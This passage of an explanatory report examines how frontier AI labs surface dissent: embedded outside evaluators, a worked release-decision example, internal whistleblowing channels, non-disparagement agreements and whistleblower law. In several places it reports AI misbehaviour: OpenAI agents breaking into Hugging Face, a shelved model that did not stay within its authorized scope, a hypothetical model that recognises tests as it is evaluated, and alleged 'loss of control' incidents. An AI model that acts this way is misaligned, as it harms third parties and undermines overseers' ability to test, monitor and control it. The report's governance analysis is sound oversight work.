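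Growth has already narrowed the group that can object with full knowledge. Until July, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to share that report with at least 200 people and give the rest a version with minimal redactions, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Two hundred people is about 4% of its September staff. If Anthropic chooses them well, it may lose few useful objections, but in a hidden profile nobody knows in advance whose information will matter.

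OpenAI's framework lets its leaders decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, so the group can't block a release by delaying its advice. That prevents deadlock, but the group has less power than the technical authority the Columbia investigators wanted, which would have controlled waivers.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator who works inside a lab can take a bad result to the public or the board without going through the lab's managers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

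Earlier outside testing left more control with the labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models, then approved what non-public information it could disclose. Other evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it would gain from deeper access, but its point about timing is sound.

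Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for its work. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. A firm that sells services alongside a lab has its own reasons to soften bad news.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its findings. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, though it can request redactions in narrow categories such as customer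 data. It also encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

OpenAI moved later and gave less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September the company published principles for assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are published. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four research labs: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

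Transluce's pilot with OpenAI gives test results a good route to the board. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and that Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and workspace, and it will publicly report which requests for more access OpenAI declined.

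A worried employee has a much harder time using the same route. If someone who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story carried by Head Topics. Under terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to people who are not on the list. But a researcher who is afraid of her manager is unlikely to approach an assessor who must then tell the company.

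Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticized these limits and disclosed that its parent organization has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

Even evaluators with generous access get far more material than they can read. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. At Anthropic, METR has only six researchers, who will depend on employees to tell them where to look.

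How long the evaluators stay matters too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, starting in early December. If staff take months to trust an outsider, a six-week visit will end before the most useful conversations begin.

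### The release OpenAI called off

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The unwelcome result had therefore reached people who could stop the release, and they acted on it.

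The decision is better evidence of candor than a statement about lively debate, because OpenAI had to give something up to make it. But it came two months after OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when its leaders were probably looking for this kind of failure. A clear test result is about the easiest bad news to deliver at such a time, so the decision doesn't show how the company would treat a vaguer doubt when its leaders were less alert.

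Outsiders can't tell who first reported the result, whether a manager softened it, whether anyone argued for releasing the model anyway, or whether OpenAI had set the limit before it saw the result. The model may also have had commercial or technical problems that made it easier to give up. And the public is more likely to learn of a decision to shelve a model than of a warning that leaders ignored. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Those claims have not yet been tested in court.

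The new evaluators could answer some of these questions, but not all of them in public. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include a shelved model. Transluce's findings would still go to the board's committee.

Anthropic has since made a broader decision of the same kind. On November 30, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). His explanation doesn't show whether a staff member's warning prompted the pause.

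### A release decision, step by step

Suppose a lab will release a model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%. The model has passed the standard tests, and based on those alone, all six people advising on the release would put the chance at 0.5%. But three of them know more. A tester has seen a few transcripts in which the model wrote that it was probably being tested. A security engineer has found two hours missing from the monitoring logs. A data engineer has found some of the test questions in the training data.

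Suppose each of these facts is three times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe, and that they are otherwise unrelated. Each fact then multiplies the odds by three. Someone who knows one fact should put the chance at 1.5%, and someone who knows two at 4.3%. All three together give odds of

(0.005 / 0.995) × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.136

or a chance of about 12%. This is a hidden profile. All six advisers would release the model on what they know alone, and their average estimate is 1%. If each fact has a 30% chance of coming up in an open discussion, all three will come up in fewer than 3 meetings out of 100.

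On Monday, everyone therefore sends a coordinator an estimate and a list of what they have seen. On Tuesday, the coordinator circulates the evidence without the estimates. On Wednesday, everyone estimates again. The tester now says 12%, and so does the head of safety, who will make the decision and is not responsible for the launch date. The head of product says 4.3%, because he thinks the missing logs and the odd transcripts have the same cause and should count as one piece of evidence.

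Thursday's meeting can go straight to that disagreement. The people with the highest estimates speak first, and the head of safety speaks last. In a short premortem, the group adds a danger nobody had listed, that customers might switch off the monitoring. The head of safety postpones the release for a week so the testers can run new questions with complete logs.

The model passes. The head of safety thinks a pass is five times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, so she lowers her estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe to 2.6%. The tester thinks the model may have recognized the new test as well, so she treats a pass as only 1.5 times as likely from a safe model.

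| | Tester | Head of product | Head of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, from what each has seen | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wednesday, after reading everyone's evidence | 12% | 4.3% | 12% |
| After the new test | 8.3% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The head of safety decides to release the model, on condition that customers can't turn off the monitoring. The tester's dissent goes into the record in her own words: "The model may have recognized the new test. I put the risk at 8%, above our limit." She adds what would show that she was right, such as the monitors catching the model outside its permissions. The head of safety writes a reply and commits the lab to withdrawing the model if that happens. The coordinator sends the evidence, all three rounds of estimates, the dissent and the reply to the board's safety committee three working days before the release.

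The committee can see that the disagreement is about how much a pass should count without being expert in every test. It can put that question to an outside evaluator while there is still time to stop the release. If the monitors then find nothing for three months, the tester wasn't necessarily wrong, since even she gave the model a 92% chance of being safe. The lab would have to compare her estimates with the results of many releases before concluding that she worries too much.

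## Designing an internal reporting channel

In the worked example, the tester could record her dissent because the head of safety had asked for it. A researcher who suspects that a manager removed a failed test from the evidence is worse off, because the person she would normally tell may be the one who did it. She needs a reporting channel, a formal way to raise concerns outside the management chain.

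OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules for their internal reporting channels. OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced it with a 13-page version on January 12, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic published its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy in December 2025. According to the update log on its website, it gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and made that version public on March 24 (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the RSP, in force since July, also lists what the channel must offer.

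### What staff can report

A noncompliance report is a staff member's report that the company may have broken its own safety policy, which at Anthropic is the RSP. Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only these reports. Other policies, still unpublished in December 2025, dealt with lawbreaking and other misconduct, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people who want to raise concerns at AI companies. Anthropic's staff may have more protection than outsiders can see. In its late-2025 response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the company said its rules also cover pressure to lower safety standards, misleading statements to outsiders, and safety concerns that don't involve a policy violation.

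A narrow scope lets whoever handles a report compare the facts with a written text. But the scope shrinks whenever the company loosens that text. If an employee had found in 2025 that Anthropic was training a model past a certain level without the safeguards it had promised, she could have filed a noncompliance report. Anthropic has since dropped that pledge except in limited circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, so a report of the same facts might now count only as disagreement with strategy. The aims in its Frontier Safety Roadmap wouldn't help her either, because Anthropic calls them public goals, not hard commitments.

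OpenAI accepts a far wider range of reports. Staff can report misconduct, which includes breaking the law or a company policy, and AI safety concerns, which OpenAI defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Staff can raise a safety concern even if nobody has broken a rule. For example, a researcher can report that a safeguard is too weak or that the launch process has a gap.

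OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently, and which category applies often depends on intent. An intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct, while noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework counts as an AI safety concern. A researcher who discovers that nobody ran a required test usually can't tell whether someone skipped it on purpose. OpenAI could avoid this problem by treating every apparent breach of the framework as misconduct until it knows why the breach happened.

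OpenAI asks only for a reasonable belief, and Anthropic said in the survey that it protects people who report in good faith without being certain. A channel's written policy should make clear near the top that proof isn't required, since many people think they need solid data before they speak up.

### Who can report, and who can guess the author

OpenAI's policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Contractors must tell their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI's employees or an emergency. An appendix extends the protection to former employees and job applicants in the European Union, where the law requires it. Anthropic wrote its policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thought it also seemed to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate Anthropic's models.

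OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports online. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, and Anthropic uses a platform run by NAVEX, which sells reporting systems. Both systems let the company send the reporter questions without learning who she is. Such questions matter because OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report.

Software can't keep someone anonymous if her report contains a fact that only she knew. An Anthropic employee who answered questions about the channel in an online discussion said there wasn't much the company could do about this beyond its commitments against retaliation. OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to find out who had written an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version omits that ban, which OpenAI could restore without giving anything up.

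An investigator can also make a report's author harder to guess. Suppose three people ran a suspicious test. If the investigator asks for the logs of that test alone, a manager guessing at random has a one in three chance of identifying the author. If she asks for the logs of all eight tests from that month, run by 24 different people, the chance falls to one in 24. Reports based on a widely read document are safer still. For example, any of the 200 or more Anthropic employees who see an unredacted Risk Report could have noticed an omission in it.

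### Who receives a report

Under OpenAI's 2024 policy, staff could take concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the legal team's role because the same lawyers would have to respond on the company's behalf. In 2026 OpenAI put its Compliance team in charge of the Integrity Line and of tracking each concern. AIWI welcomed the change in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) but could not tell how independent that team is from the lawyers, human resources and executives. Managers also keep some influence, because the investigator in a misconduct case gathers the facts and then reports to the appropriate manager for "alignment on outcome".

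When someone at OpenAI escalates an AI safety concern, Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If so, they can close the matter. Otherwise they can take it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. That is reasonable when colleagues honestly disagree about a risk, because an investigator can't settle that. It works less well when someone has withheld evidence, because the reviewers may find that every executive was properly involved and not realize that all of them saw an incomplete file.

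At Anthropic, reports of noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy and knows it better than almost anyone. But the RSO also approves releases and decides how to interpret the policy. A report that a release broke the rules could therefore go to the person who had approved it and could rule that the policy allowed it. Under the current RSP, staff can choose among several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO.

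A reporting channel also needs a second recipient for complaints about the first. When the Anthropic employee described the channel, Sam McCandlish was the RSO, and anyone who didn't trust him could write to the board instead. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a board member, handled those reports. Readers doubted that she could fairly judge a complaint about her brother. The employee thought she would be fair, but said he would email another director in such a case and suggest adding that option. Under the version published in December 2025, reports about the RSO, by then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, still went to her.

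The RSP now requires that at least one board member receive any report about the RSO. Daniela Amodei could be that board member, and the RSP has no separate rule for reports about the chief executive. A stronger rule would name a director who is neither an executive nor related to one, and would cover complaints about any senior leader. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, and may notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegations are serious. But AIWI found no separate process for reports about OpenAI's senior leaders.

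### Deadlines, answers and appeals

OpenAI said in the late-2025 survey that its policy set no deadlines. Under the 2026 version, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. It may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

AIWI praised these deadlines, but OpenAI set them only for misconduct. OpenAI notifies people who raise AI safety concerns once the review has ended, but does not promise when that will be. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, but its RSP does not define "promptly".

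As with the State Department's Dissent Channel, 30 days is too long when a decision is about to be made. Whoever receives a report about a pending decision should therefore have to share its substance with the decision-makers before they decide.

In 2024, OpenAI decided case by case whether to give feedback to people who reported safety concerns, and offered it only to those who gave their names. It now promises to tell everyone who reports a concern, even anonymously, when it has finished its review. This is an improvement, but a researcher who hears only that a review has ended may conclude that reporting is useless. She needs to know what the reviewers checked, what they concluded and what will change, even if they leave out confidential details about colleagues.

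An appeal matters most when Compliance or the RSO decides that there is nothing to investigate, because nobody else may look at the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies and gave each a zero for appeals. OpenAI's revision did not add an appeal, and the RSP does not require one. Anthropic must, however, update its board every quarter on noncompliance reports, including those it rejected. Directors may still learn of a rejected report up to three months late, from an account written by the people who rejected it. If the reporter could attach a page of her own, directors would also read her account, though the delay would remain.

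| | Anthropic, under the RSP | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | A choice that includes the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO | Managers, human resources, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Usually colleagues and managers, otherwise Compliance |
| What follows | An investigation and a written record | An investigation | A review of whether the right people are deciding |
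| First reply | No fixed date | Within 2 business days | No fixed date |
| Next update | No fixed date | Within 30 days | When the review ends |
| What the board hears | A quarterly update, and prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk | The Audit Committee may hear of serious allegations | The Safety and Security Committee may hear, if Compliance escalates the concern |
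| Appeal | None required | None stated | None stated |

### One report at Anthropic

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic reads the unredacted Risk Report and notices that it leaves out a sabotage test a model failed. She can start by asking about it. The employee who described the reporting channel said that in reality he would post in whichever Slack channel seemed most appropriate, as colleagues occasionally did when they wanted to check something. If she would rather not ask in front of colleagues, the revised policy lets her make an informal inquiry about a possible violation. She doesn't have to accuse anyone, and she may learn that the test had a bug.

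If the answer doesn't satisfy her, she has to find the formal channel. When the employee tried this himself, he remembered that there was probably a shortcut link but not its name, so he searched a list of the company's links about the RSP until he found it. He then added a few other names for it so the next person would find it sooner. The link led to a two-page policy, and from there to the outside platform. The platform is open to the public, so someone can use it from a home computer or after leaving the company.

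The researcher describes the omission on the platform and can upload documents. She gets a random password so that she can log in later to answer questions and read replies. If she suspects that the RSO approved the omission, she can choose another recipient. Anthropic must investigate the report promptly, record its findings and, if she was right, take corrective action.

Her report could still stall when someone judges how much the omission matters. Anthropic has to notify the board promptly only if it finds that the report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. An investigator could agree that the test was missing, decide that this made no difference to the overall risk, and leave the matter for the next quarterly update. Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedure. The reviewer could confirm that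 someone investigated the report and wrote down the findings, but couldn't establish whether the findings were right.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. The Future of Life Institute scored the three companies anyway in November 2025, giving up to ten points for each policy feature. Its scores for Anthropic and OpenAI predate Anthropic's published policy and OpenAI's revised one.

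| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Separate route for reports about executives | 7 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

All five companies had some way to report anonymously, but none scored more than 3 for what happens after a report. A company can buy an anonymous platform in a few weeks. Independent investigators who understand AI are much harder to find, and they cause more trouble for managers.

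Google's rating depends on whether one believes its account of its internal policies. In its survey response, Google said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and a final outcome within 90, and lets people escalate if it misses a deadline. Those terms would be better than those OpenAI or Anthropic has published. Yet the scorers gave Google zero for acknowledging reports within a week, possibly because they could not check its answer. When asked for a public policy, Google pointed to its general code of conduct. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands placed Google in the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

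In its survey answers, xAI said that its unpublished policy explicitly covers only violations of laws and regulations. Staff can report to their manager, human resources, the legal department or a public authority. So a researcher who thinks the company has broken its safety framework, but not the law, can't count on the policy to cover her.

Meta did not take part in the 2025 survey. It received full marks for having an outside firm run a reporting channel and zero on everything specific to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) called the scores for Meta's policy reasonable but said Meta's suppression of dissent undermined them. For governance and accountability, it gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns company structure.

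### Staff who don't know or trust the channel

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier labs and found that many did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Others suspected that a report would achieve nothing or get them into trouble. At least one former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had attended training on the channel.

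AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and the people who respond to such a group may be unusually worried. But a lab can easily fix the practical problems they described. It can train everyone, so that attending doesn't single anyone out. It can also ask 50 randomly chosen employees to find the reporting page and say who would receive a report about their own department. If 20 fail, the lab should fix the page before it rewrites the policy.

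AIWI sent OpenAI a detailed evaluation of its 2024 policy. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy when it received the evaluation, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. Another AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, but AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not name the company.

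Before Anthropic published its policy, an employee argued that publishing it mattered much less than whether the company upheld it and staff saw using it as a real option. AIWI agrees that a policy is only a statement. But publishing it lets outsiders find weaknesses, as readers did when they asked who would judge a complaint about the chief executive.

AIWI advises people with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they report it internally. This is sensible because legal protection can depend on where someone reports first. AIWI supports the advice with research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, but that figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 900 of 1,000 people report internally and everyone faces the same risk, internal reporters will account for 90% of the cases.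 Comparing the risks of internal and external reporting would also require knowing how many people used each route without retaliation.

### How many reports to expect

Frequent use of an internal reporting channel can be a good sign. In 2020 the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller material lawsuits and government fines. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Welch described in the Harvard Business Review in 2018, a company one standard deviation above average in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

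The pattern resembles the finding that better hospital teams reported more errors. But it is only a correlation, and well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Lawsuits and fines are also a poor measure of AI safety, since a lab can take serious risks for years without anyone suing it.

Stubben and Welch's data came from NAVEX, which provides Anthropic's platform. In NAVEX's recent yearly benchmarks, the median company received around 1.5 reports per 100 employees. These reports cover every subject, and the largest share concerns how people treat each other at work.

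At that rate, a company of 3,500 people should expect about 52 reports a year. Suppose 5% of them concern AI safety. This figure is purely an assumption, because no lab publishes the real one. The company would then expect 2.6 safety reports a year. If reports arrive independently, the chance of a year with none is

e^(−2.6) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. The answer changes a great deal with the size of the company and the assumed share.

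| People | All reports a year | No safety reports, if 1% concern safety | If 5% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 14 | 87% | 49% | 24% |
| 3,500 | 52 | 59% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 5,300 | 80 | 45% | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A company of 3,500 with no safety reports for a year should therefore look for a reason, but it can't conclude that people are afraid. Reports may also come in clusters, because one bad release can prompt several people to report it. If they arrive three at a time on average, the company can expect fewer than one cluster a year, and the chance of a year with no reports rises from 7% to about 42%.

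Staff may also be resolving their concerns through open discussion. OpenAI tells its staff that normal discussion is often the best place for an AI safety concern, and the Anthropic employee would have tried Slack first. An anonymous survey can show whether staff are doing this or keeping quiet. The company probably has little to worry about if nearly everyone who had a safety concern raised it with their team, but the channel has failed if most of them told nobody.

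No frontier lab regularly publishes how many reports it receives. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally gave METR some information about its channel, and that Anthropic has committed to monitoring how well the policy works. Of about 70 Dutch companies studied in 2024, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A lab could publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the share it substantiated, the median time to an answer and the number of complaints about retaliation. A lab that receives only two or three safety reports a year should combine several years of them before publishing a breakdown, so that nobody can work out who wrote one.

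At NAVEX's rate, an institute of 25 people can expect roughly one report every three years. Whoever receives it will have had no practice handling reports and will probably know the person accused. Twenty such institutes could share one outside recipient, who would see seven or eight reports a year and have no stake in any of the projects. The institutes should pay her from a common fund and agree that no single director can dismiss her.

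## Protecting people who speak and setting limits on what they may share

A reporting channel does not stop an employer from retaliating against the people who use it. Retaliation is any penalty, open or subtle, for raising a concern, and contracts and laws can make it harder to impose. But an AI lab also has secrets worth protecting, since a rival or a hostile government could build a dangerous model from a stolen design. The lab may have to dismiss someone who reveals such a secret.

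### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticize the company. The clause had no end date, and people who signed could not reveal that it existed. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

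OpenAI could pressure departing employees in two ways. Its exit papers gave them 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity. The company could also exclude them from tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can cash out, so those who kept their equity might never have been able to sell it.

Sam Altman wrote on May 18 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it and hadn't known about it. Vox then published documents from the company that held the staff's equity. They gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and bore Altman's signature, though he may have signed without reading the relevant passages. Whether OpenAI had ever used this power made little difference to those who had kept quiet, because a threat alone can silence people. Later that month OpenAI released former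 staff from the non-disparagement clause, except where it bound both sides.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some past agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses without making clear that people could mention them. He said the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised a safety concern. That October, Anthropic put a similar promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy.

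These changes protect only the equity that people have already earned. Suppose a researcher receives stock worth $2 million that vests evenly over four years. If her employer dismisses her after one year, she loses the unvested $1.5 million, whatever her exit agreement allows her to say. A lab that has dropped its non-disparagement clauses can therefore still frighten staff by the way it dismisses people.

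### The SEC complaint and the right to warn

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. An SEC rule forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to report a possible breach of securities law to it. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements made no exception for such reports, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up the rewards the SEC pays to whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make these reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

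The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. But the rule covers only securities law, so it protects a researcher who tells the SEC that her company lied to investors about a safety test, but not one who reports only that the test was too easy. Anthropic's staff gained a little more protection when its shares began trading in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

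Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already argued that laws of this kind were not enough. Their open letter of June 4, 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection deals with illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

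- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested economic benefits
- to create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to let staff raise them in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

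The fourth request is the most contentious. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. But the employee would have to judge whether that process had failed, and if she were wrong, a rival would learn just as much from her disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic have since limited their non-disparagement clauses and opened anonymous channels, but neither company has granted the fourth request in its published policy.

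### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have begun to. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or another protected employee with the power to investigate.

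The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as help make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The transparency rules may prove more useful to employees, because they require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer skips a test that its framework requires, a researcher can report it without having to show that anyone could have died.

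Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal process for these reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and what they have done in response. Officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing, must see the reports every quarter. The monthly updates fill a gap in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules, which set no dates for updates on safety concerns.

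In court, an employee must show that her report probably contributed to the penalty. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard gives a lab a good reason to write down why it is dismissing someone before it does so.

SB 53 does not protect contractors, outside evaluators, or engineers with no responsibility for safety. Those engineers can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or regulation. Most safety nonprofits don't train large models, so their staff can also rely only on the general law.

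European law covers many more people. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants and people who have left, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months. People can also go straight to a regulator, and they can go public if their reports brought no appropriate action or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. An employer that punishes someone who reported must prove that it had a different and justified reason.

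The directive doesn't help someone who thinks a lab's strategy is reckless if that strategy breaks no EU rule. It also works through each member state's law, so an employee of an American lab in San Francisco can't be sure of its protection, even if the model she reports on is sold in Paris.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but it has no whistleblower rules of its own. New York's general labor law partly makes up for this by protecting employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they don't work on risk and nobody has broken a law. Before going to a public body, they must usually try in good faith to tell their employer.

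Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let foreigners acquire AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. People could not sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

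The table assumes that each person works where the law in question applies and has reasonable grounds for fearing a catastrophe.

| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | New York labor law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the government | Protected | Protected if it concerns a breach of EU law | Protected | Would be protected |
| A sales engineer tells the government | Not protected | The same | Protected | Would be protected |
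| A contractor tells the government | Not protected | The same | Protected if self-employed | Would be protected |
| A safety tester tells an outside evaluator | Not protected | Protected only if the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel | Not protected | Would not be protected |
| A safety tester tells a journalist | Not protected | Protected only as a last resort or in imminent danger | Not protected | Would not be protected |

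The fourth row matters more now that evaluators work inside labs. The evaluators depend on what staff tell them, but a researcher who speaks to one relies mainly on her employer's goodwill for protection.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. It did not name them, but the Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI used their first names in a statement on October 9.

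All three worked on safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni tested models for misalignment and was working with people at other labs on a commitment to keep models monitorable. A model is monitorable if people can follow its reasoning, which today's models mostly write out in text. Newer designs could do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

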